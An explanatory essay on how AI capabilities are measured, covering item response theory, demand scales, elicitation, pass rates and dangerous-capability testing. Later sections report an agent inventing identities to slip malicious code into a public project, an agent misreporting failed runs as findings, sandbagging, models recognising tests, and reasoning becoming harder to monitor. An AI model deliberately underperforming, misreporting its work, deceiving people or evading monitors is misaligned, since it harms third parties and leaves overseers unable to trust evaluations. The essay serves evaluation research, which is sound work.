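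Of the papers, 53.4% gave some evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. These percentages are approximate because agreement between two reviewers of the same paper averaged 0.524, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Some or all items in 21.1% of the benchmarks required a structured answer format such as JSON. Bean and colleagues advise evaluators to test formatting separately and allow a model to retry, so that a misplaced bracket doesn't count as a failure of reasoning. They also suggest including several phrasings of the same question, which human examinations seldom do.

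### Separating ability from difficulty

Even when every item is valid, a score depends on how many of the items are hard. Psychologists therefore assign the test-taker an ability and each item a difficulty, or demand, on the same scale. In the simplest version, the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − demand)))

When a model's ability equals an item's demand, the model succeeds half the time. A model with an ability of 2 passes 73% of items with a demand of 1 and 27% of items with a demand of 3. On a test made up of these two kinds of items, it scores 64% if four-fifths are the easier kind and 36% if only one-fifth are.

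The ability is 2 in both cases, and an evaluator who knows the demands can calculate it from either test. Under the formula, the log odds of success equal the ability minus the demand. On the easier items, the log odds are ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1, and adding the demand of 1 gives an ability of 2.

Guessing can make a model's ability look higher than it is. Suppose the harder items are multiple-choice questions with four options, and the model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer. Its success rate on them rises from 27% to 45%, and an evaluator who ignored guessing would estimate its ability at 2.8. Some versions of the formula therefore include a minimum chance of success.

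The formula belongs to item response theory, which usually estimates the abilities of test-takers and the demands of items together, from a table of who got which items right. This works well for people because the population of test-takers is fairly stable. But new AI models appear every few months, and including them can change the estimated difficulty of the items, and therefore the estimated abilities of older models. The ADeLe Team make this objection to a general capability index that Epoch AI introduced in 2025. The standard method also cannot estimate the difficulty of an item that no model has attempted.

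With a specification, the evaluator can also derive the demand from the item itself. In the line puzzle, for instance, the demand could be the number of facts a solver has to chain together. The evaluator can then estimate a single model's ability without data from other models, and predict its success on items nobody has tried.

### Inferring several abilities at once

Most tasks require more than one ability. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent in a simulated arena that fails to reach a reward behind a wall. The agent may lack object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. It may also have forgotten which wall the reward was behind, or be unable to get there. If it does well on other tasks that require memory and navigation, a lack of object permanence is the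 most likely explanation.

Burden and colleagues turned this reasoning into a calculation. The evaluator lists the features of each task, such as the distance to the reward, and the abilities that might matter, and writes formulas that connect them to the chance of success. Burden and colleagues call the result a measurement layout. When a task requires both sight and navigation, the formula multiplies the two chances, so an agent with a 50% chance of seeing the reward and a 90% chance of navigating to it has a 45% chance of success. A program then infers the abilities that best explain the agent's results.

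They tried this on 68 entrants in the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition for agents in such an arena, using 69 simple tasks. For one agent that succeeded 54% of the time, the program estimated a navigation ability of 2.50 on a scale that ends at 5.3. The standard deviation was 1.08, which is large because 69 tasks provide little data. Still, when the researchers held back a fifth of the tasks and predicted the results, the estimates gave better predictions than the average score did for agents that succeeded between 20% and 70% of the time. For agents that nearly always succeed or fail, the average score already predicts the results well.

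Nobody knew the entrants' true abilities, so the researchers also ran a blind test. One team invented 30 artificial agents with known strengths and weaknesses, and another team tried to infer these from the agents' results on tests of object permanence. The second team described about three-quarters of the agents correctly. It missed the "fraudsters", agents that imitated object permanence by tricks such as going to the place where they last saw the reward. The layout had no term for such tricks, so the calculation couldn't distinguish them from real object permanence. A measurement layout can detect only shortcuts that somebody has thought of, as is also true of the word-overlap items that McCoy and colleagues wrote.

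### General scales of demand

An expert has to write a new measurement layout for each set of tasks. Several of the same researchers, including José Hernández-Orallo, later developed scales that apply to any text-based question. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defines 18 of them, each running from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover knowledge of particular fields. The other two rate how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. A separate rating measures how hard the answer is to guess.

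The length scale allows for a common way of making benchmarks harder, which is to put more steps in each question. Suppose a question contains ten easy additions and the model must get all ten right. If it gets each one right 95% of the time, it will pass only about 60% of such questions.

A written rubric describes each level and gives three examples. A false-belief story might be at level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning. In the supplement to the *Nature* version of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) explain that the levels refer to human populations. At level 3, for example, there is a better than 95% chance that at least one person in a group of 1,000 answers correctly.

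GPT-4o used these rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample of the questions and settled their disagreements through rounds of discussion. GPT-4o's ratings were close to theirs, with an average index of agreement of 0.86. Researchers generally regard 0.7 as good.

To estimate a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues use only the questions that place no higher demand on any other scale. They calculate the share the model answered correctly at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve to these shares. The ability is essentially the level at which the curve passes 50%. An ability of 4 means that the model would get about half of such questions right at level 4, not that it has mastered them. The 18 abilities together form the model's profile.

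Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If the evaluator repeated each level 5 question another 500 times, the model's average would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because the share of correct answers at each level would be the same.

The ratings can also show whether a benchmark measures what its designers intended. A civil service examination that supposedly tests logical reasoning also relies heavily on most of the other abilities, while three benchmarks of reasoning about time cover only a narrow range of difficulty. For nine of 14 benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues found no overlap between the abilities the designers claimed to measure and those the questions measured. Their standard is strict, because a benchmark that requires the claimed ability can still fall short if its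 questions don't cover a range of levels.

### Do the scales predict new results?

If the scales capture what makes questions hard, they should help predict whether a model will answer a new question correctly. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 15 models, from early OpenAI models to o1. For each model, they trained a random forest, which combines many simple decision trees, to predict success from a question's ratings on the scales.

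They compared it with two predictors that used only the question's text. One was a random forest that used word vectors, which are lists of numbers representing how people use each word. The other was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict success. The *Nature* supplement adds a simpler predictor, which uses only GPT-4o's rating of a question's difficulty on a scale from 1 to 5.

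The table shows the chance that each method gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. A perfect predictor would score 1. Using only the model's average score gives 0.50 because it assigns the same probability to every question. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| Predictor | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
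|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Word vectors | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| One difficulty rating | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| All demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The demand ratings had no advantage over the fine-tuned Llama on familiar tasks, but they did better on new ones. Their probabilities were also more accurate. On new benchmarks they were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for Llama. (Microsoft's *ADeLe* describes the method as about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o. This seems to be GPT-4o's figure of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which is not a percentage of correct predictions.)

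On new benchmarks, a single difficulty rating did about as well as the fine-tuned Llama and achieved roughly four-fifths of the full set's improvement over chance. Descriptions of a question's demands clearly help with prediction, but dividing those demands into 18 kinds adds less than the comparison with Llama suggests.

The ability profile has weaker support than the ratings. The random forest doesn't use the profile at all, since it learns directly from the ratings and the model's past results. Zhou and colleagues also tested the profile itself. They applied the formula for ability and demand to each of the 18 scales and combined the results with the chance of guessing correctly:

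S = [(P₁ʳ + P₂ʳ + … + P₁₈ʳ + gʳ) / 19]^(1/r)

Here *P*₁ to *P*₁₈ are the chances of success on each scale, *g* is the chance of a correct guess, and *r* controls how much a single low value reduces the prediction. With *r* at 0.25, the best of the three reported values, the formula scored 0.757. The random forest scored 0.838 on familiar tasks, and a version that used only a question's unusualness, length and guessability scored 0.742. The formula, which combines a model's 18 abilities, therefore predicted the model's results only slightly better than three features that have little to do with reasoning or knowledge.

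The advantage over Llama was also small for the strongest model. On new benchmarks, predictions for o1 scored 0.710 using the ratings and 0.704 using the fine-tuned Llama, though the ratings still gave more accurate probabilities. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the collection had too few very hard questions. The ADeLe Team acknowledge that much more powerful models have appeared since they built the collection, so the shortage has probably worsened.

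### Is an ability the same in every context?

One of the artificial agents in Burden and colleagues' blind test had robust object permanence in tasks with cups but passed only 10% of the others. Their layout had no term for the type of task, so the failures counted as evidence that the agent lacked object permanence and struggled with platforms, which were present in every object-permanence task except those with cups. A term for the type of task would have helped. But if evaluators need a new term for every context, they are no longer measuring an ability that carries over from one task to another, and might as well report a separate score for each context.

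The general scales have a similar problem with wording. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) says the scales resolve the debate over whether AI can reason, because tests with conflicting results demand different levels of the same abilities. That probably explains some of the conflicts, but not why GPT-5.4 did much better on one wording of the line puzzle than on an equivalent one. Zhou and colleagues note that similar phrasings would typically get the same ratings, so the scales would predict the same result for both.

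An estimated ability can also depend on which questions the evaluator collects. Repeating the level-5 questions didn't change Llama's estimated ability, but replacing them with others at the same level might. The *Nature* supplement acknowledges that the method depends on which demands tend to occur together in the collection. It also reports that, among questions where spatial reasoning was the main demand, models didn't fail more often as that demand increased. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of suitable questions. Until models are tested on more of them, estimates of spatial ability are hard to interpret.

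The upper end of each curve depends partly on an assumption that every model fails at level 20. Because the collection had few very hard questions, Zhou and colleagues added an imaginary point at that level and gave it half of the total weight in the fit. The assumption matters most for strong models, whose estimated abilities can exceed 5 even though the ratings don't distinguish levels above that.

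### The best of twenty prompts

An evaluator who searches for good conditions, as Harding and Sharadin's protocol requires, can find a high score by luck. Suppose 20 prompts are equally good, and the model has a 50% chance of answering any item correctly with any of them. The evaluator tries each prompt on 50 items and reports the best score. The standard deviation of a single score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.071

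or about 7 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the true rate, so the best prompt appears to score about 63%. There is also an 88% chance that at least one prompt reaches 60%.

A critic who searches for the prompt on which the model scores worst makes the same mistake in the other direction, and would report about 37%. Both calculations assume that chance affects the score on each prompt independently. If the model tends to give the same answers whatever the prompt, the scores rise and fall together and the error is smaller.

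The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of items and measure the model's success on another. The chosen prompt's expected score on the fresh items is 50% again. The second set has to be large enough, since the score's standard deviation would be 7 points with 50 items and 2.5 with 400. A larger first set also helps, since the best of the 20 prompts would average about 54% on 500 items.

The set used to choose a prompt and the set used to confirm it should follow the same specification. If the evaluator chose a prompt on lines of ten people and confirmed it on lines of a thousand, the score could drop because the lines are longer rather than because the prompt's first score was partly luck.

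### Matched conditions

Uneven searching can also make one model look better than another. If an evaluator tries 20 prompts on one model and only one on another that is equally good, the first will score about 13 points higher on average in the example above. Evaluators should do the same amount of searching for each model, even if they end up with a different prompt for each.

Matched conditions are meant to give people and models a comparable opportunity to show the ability, including instructions, practice and room for intermediate work. The conditions need not be identical, as in Lampinen's comparison of trained people with models that saw a few examples.

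Readers can check the match only if evaluators report the conditions. Carro and colleagues recommend that evaluators state the model's exact version, whether it is a fine-tuned variant, and whether they tested the raw model or a finished assistant. They also ask for settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens, and for any tools, limits on tokens or queries, and relevant hardware.

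Some resources are hard to match because evaluators can measure them in more than one way. Two models with the same token limit may be able to write different amounts of text, since their tokenisers can divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. An evaluator could set equal limits on time or cost instead, but a slower or more expensive model would then get less computation. To test what each model can do at all, it is better to raise the limit for both until their scores stop improving. A company comparing models for a product with a fixed budget should match the cost.

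## What a score can be used to decide

Matching the cost suits a company choosing software. It would suit a government much less if it were trying to learn whether a model could help someone carry out an attack, since an attacker may be willing to spend far more than a customer. Carro and colleagues note that developers and regulators use capability tests to decide whether a system is safe to release, while businesses use them to find out whether it can take over particular tasks.

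Different decisions need different claims about the same model. A business needs to know how well the model usually does under the conditions of the job, which Harding and Sharadin would call a deployment-specific ability. Anyone assessing how dangerous the model is needs to know the best it could do under any conditions a user could arrange. A ranking or a chart of progress over time is informative only if the models were tested under the same conditions.

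### Five tries at the same task

Suppose a model succeeds on 70% of its tries at a task, and each try is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of five tries succeeds is

1 − 0.3⁵ ≈ 99.8%

and the chance that all five succeed is

0.7⁵ ≈ 17%

Someone who can run the model five times and keep the best result will almost certainly get what they want. A company that has the model do the task five times a day, with nobody checking the results, will have at least one failure on about five days in six.

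The first figure is useful only to people who can recognise a success. A programmer with a good set of tests can find the one program in five that works, but a patient who can't tell which of five diagnoses is right doesn't benefit from having the right one among them.

Both figures also depend on the tries being independent. If the model always succeeds at 70% of the tasks and never at the others, the chance is 70% whether the user needs one success or five. Evaluators can't distinguish these cases using an average from single tries, so they have to repeat the same tasks.

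OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra five times on each question in a test of finding the right figures in spreadsheets and reports. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Its accuracy on a single attempt could have been anywhere from 62.5%, if it always got the remaining questions wrong, to 92.5%, if it got each of them right four times out of five. The figure for all five attempts is more useful to an employer who wants to leave the model unattended.

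### Epoch AI's test on its own work

The research group Epoch AI has tried to measure usual performance directly by giving models the work that its own staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in an October 2026 round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would.

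In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), each task has a list of things Epoch would expect from an employee, and a model's score is the share of them that its work met. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. The leaders in October, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

A model that scores 65% may have met only the easy items, so it hasn't necessarily done two-thirds of the job. Epoch would have rejected or revised each of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run.

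In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra confused performance with competence. It had to run a pilot experiment on other models, and it set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do.

Newer models took the test in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect of a contractor when analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so a user could not rely on a model to choose the best of its five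 tries.

The same two models lead Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, and GPT-6.2 Astra is roughly level with it. A company that used the index to choose between them would have expected them to perform about equally, but they were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work.

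Hong, Burnham and Bye give several reasons why benchmark results can differ from performance in real work. Benchmark designers often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do, and they favour tasks that are easy to grade. Developers sometimes also train models for the test. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise* translates the index into levels of human expertise. It similarly warns that a model at the "Domain Expert" level is as accurate as experts on closed-ended benchmark questions, but not necessarily their equal in other respects.

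No model met the standard on any task, partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. It had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops the tasks that models can do, the remaining tasks will always make models look unready. The study also covers only one employer and a few tasks, so it's a much better guide to whether Epoch can hand its work over to models than to whether a law firm can.

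OpenAI's records of its own staff's work show that agents' success rates vary widely with the type of task, even within one company. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring model training and 72% when answering technical questions, but only 29% when building environments for training and testing and 25% when writing code to run models. Someone who wanted an agent to write that code would learn little from the overall figure. OpenAI also warns that employees may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved, so the rise since March may not be due only to better models.

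A carefully made benchmark of professional work can still be a poor guide to what happens in practice. Hundreds of experts helped OpenAI build GDPval, a set of realistic tasks from many occupations. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* notes that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it while the economic effects of AI remained muted. Those muted effects are weaker evidence than Epoch's own test, because companies may be slow to adopt a tool that works. User complaints are weaker still, since unhappy people may be more likely to post, but they can suggest what to test next. The blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports mostly negative feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra despite its high scores, and attributes this to the model's difficulty in working out what the user wants. Most benchmarks don't test for this difficulty because they state the task precisely.

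### Rankings and records of progress

Comparing models requires equal test conditions, but those conditions need not resemble any particular job. Conditions are seldom equal when developers publish their own results. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* found few benchmarks that OpenAI and Anthropic had run under identical conditions, so it had to limit its comparison to tests with similar protocols and results from third parties.

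Unequal conditions don't always invalidate a result, though. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it reported that the model scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step assignments. IBTimes UK notes that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model took over. To close the gap over the full set, Fable would have had to score about 75 points higher on those nine tasks than on the others, which is very unlikely. OpenAI also ran Fable at its maximum reasoning setting and Astra at "xhigh", which if anything should have favoured Fable.

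The settings are a bigger problem for OpenAI's other claim, that Astra cost about 5% as much per task. Running a model at its maximum setting may cost a lot more for a small improvement. Zvi notes that Fable 5.2 leads an index from the company Artificial Analysis at its maximum setting, but at "xhigh" it ties with its rivals at 62 points.

Progress is also hard to track because the test itself changes. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* follows two models through three versions of the Artificial Analysis index, released within about a week.

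| Version of the index | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 66 | 61 |
| 4.2 | 57 | 55 |
| 4.3 | 53 | 53 |

Fable 5.1 lost 13 points and its lead in a week, although the model had not changed. Artificial Analysis had good reasons for changing its evaluation. It dropped a test that had become too easy and raised the share of private questions from 20% to 45% so that models could not do well by memorising. But comparing a new model's score on version 4.3 with an old model's score on version 4.1.1 would underestimate the progress between them. Rerunning the old models on each new version, and charting scores from one version only, avoids this problem.

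### Low scores in tests for danger

A model that fails under the conditions evaluators tried might succeed under others, so people who test for dangerous abilities treat a low score as a lower bound on what the model could do.

A model may fail for a trivial reason. Epoch AI explains that some models score below random guessing on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, because an answer in the wrong format earns no points. A company whose software needs that format could reasonably count these failures against a model, but they are almost irrelevant to someone assessing danger, since a malicious user can read an answer in any format.

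Official guidance therefore asks evaluators to make a serious effort at elicitation, which means searching for the conditions under which a model performs at its best. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks the companies that sign it to use state-of-the-art elicitation methods, including better prompts, tools, scaffolds, more computation and fine-tuning. These methods should at least match what a realistic malicious user could manage. Companies should also reduce the risk that a model deceives its evaluators by performing below its ability.

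The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has tested more than 30 advanced systems, including for abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology. Scaffolds remain a key factor in improving those abilities, according to techUK's summary, *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*.

Even on harmless tasks, elicitation can change a model's score by well over 10 points, as extra reasoning did on the line puzzle and a change of scaffold did on GAIA. So if a model scored 10 points below a danger threshold in a test with one scaffold and a small budget, it would be unsafe to conclude that the model could not reach the threshold.

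Anthropic's biology tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 show the difficulty. Teams of people worked with the model on two research scenarios. According to passages quoted in Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without a model, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

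Some of the shortfall may come from the significant trouble the teams had with the product and its tools, which Anthropic says was not necessarily the model's fault. Better software could raise the results without any change to the model. Anthropic also found persistent failures of judgement, such as overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work. Those look more like limits of the model, though a team with enough expertise might correct them. Zvi agreed with the decision not to move the model into a higher risk category for biology but complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear what result would have changed it. The complaint is fair, because if nobody fixes a threshold in advance, a developer can interpret any increase as another modest step.

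### Why no search can prove an ability absent

If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding at a harmful task on each try, evaluators who test it 100 times will see no successes about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). A malicious user who makes 1,000 tries has a 63% chance of at least one success. After 100 failures in a row, the evaluators can conclude with 95% confidence only that the success rate under those conditions is below about 3%.

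More tries would lower that limit but never bring it to zero. Evaluators also couldn't use them to estimate how the model would perform under other conditions. The prompts, tools and kinds of fine-tuning they have tried are not a random sample of all the possible ones, and one clever idea may succeed where thousands of ordinary prompts failed.

Evaluators can still make a limited claim, for example that a skilled team with certain tools and a certain budget, free to fine-tune the model, failed to get it to do the task. Such a claim can support a decision to release the model if the team had considerably more skill and money than the people who might misuse it. Better scaffolds may appear after the release and make the claim out of date, so evaluators need to include a safety margin and repeat the test.

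A wider search can itself be dangerous. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that AISI deliberately gave models internet access because it considers a model's true capability hard to test outside a real-world environment. In one run, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to win over a maintainer. The test produced evidence that a sealed environment could not have, but it imposed on people who had never agreed to take part. Evaluators may have to accept a less complete search, and say so, rather than improve their estimate this way.

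### When a model recognises the test

The obstacles so far have been unintended problems with the test, but a model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A model can do this without an elaborate plan if it has learned in training that doing badly in certain situations leads to a better outcome.

A model that holds back only in tests has to recognise them, and recent models often seem to do so. AISI tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of the episodes of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese report on the results. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

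A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to measure whether models act on it. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined transcripts of its behaviour, and a judge scored how far awareness of being tested shaped what the model did. The judge connected that awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices made the model's behaviour look better or worse, or by how much. Readers need to know this, cheema argues, to decide how far to trust the rest of the results.

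Test awareness affects the evidence differently depending on whether a test measures ability or willingness. If a model recognises a test of ability and still solves the problem, it has shown that it can, so awareness casts doubt only on its failures. Tests of willingness examine whether a model would do something harmful if it had the chance. Good behaviour in these tests is doubtful if the model has noticed the test, because it may behave differently when it thinks the situation is real.

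Harding and Sharadin's proposed perturbation test can show that a model isn't trying, but it was not meant for a model that conceals this. Such a model could pass its failure off as honest by giving wrong answers that still change when the numbers in the question change. Evaluators have instead looked for signs of intent in the chain of thought, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the chain of thought is becoming less informative. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of the properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening faster than they had expected.

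These findings concern what models can do when instructed, or what they write when they suspect they are being tested. They don't show that models are deliberately failing tests of dangerous abilities, and most low scores probably have more ordinary causes. But they weaken one of the main ways to find out, which is to read what the model writes. Evaluators can add checks that don't depend on this, such as testing whether a little fine-tuning raises the score a lot. A model that fails easy items while solving harder ones of the same kind also deserves a closer look.

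Evaluators need separate evidence about a model's ability and its willingness, because a decision that depends on one can go badly wrong if the evidence is about the other. A model that can't do something harmful is safe in that respect even after someone removes its safeguards, but one that merely won't do it is safe only until someone fine-tunes it, finds a persuasive prompt or steals a copy. A low score therefore gives a regulator little reassurance if the developer reporting it doesn't know whether the model was unable or unwilling to do the task.

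### The cost of being wrong

Overstating what a model can do gives sellers an excuse for unreliable products. If an agent does a customer's accounts correctly on one try in five, the seller can truthfully say that it is able to do them and blame the four failures on the customer's prompt. Undetected cheating on the test makes this worse, since it adds successes to the score that the customer will never see. The seller of a product should have to show that the model succeeds under the conditions in which people will use it.

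Inflated claims also cause alarm. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that influential forecasts of superintelligence rely on benchmarks of clear-cut tasks that a computer can grade, and greatly overestimate the length of the tasks that AI can complete in real research. Naam cites records from inside OpenAI and Google, which show success on much shorter tasks and slower growth between June and October than the forecasts implied.

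Naam's argument is strong on usual performance, which is what matters for predicting how soon AI will replace researchers, but much weaker on what a model could do at its best. Records of everyday work include vague instructions and missing files, and employees choose which tasks to hand over. Such records may not show an abrupt improvement in the worst conditions, or an ability that no employee has reason to use. Inferring from them that a model is harmless would be the forecasters' mistake in reverse.

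The opposite error, understating an ability, can lead people to miss a risk. A criminal doesn't need work of a professional standard. Someone who can repair a plan that is 65% right may find it very useful, and someone who can test the results needs only one success in many tries. So a regulator who reads that no model met Epoch's employee standard on any task could be wrong to conclude that the models are not yet good enough to be dangerous.

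Developers can decide before testing how much searching for dangerous abilities is enough and what result would stop a release, with stricter limits where the possible harm is greater. This is more practical than assuming that a model has every dangerous ability that nobody has ruled out. Nobody can rule one out completely, so a developer who made that assumption could never release anything, and people would soon stop listening to the warnings.

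Overstating competence can also harm safety. AISI says it is typical to have one AI agent monitor another and stop it before it does harm. Whether the monitor is good enough depends on its usual performance, not its best results. If it catches 70% of harmful actions and five agents each attempt one, it will catch all five only 17% of the time.
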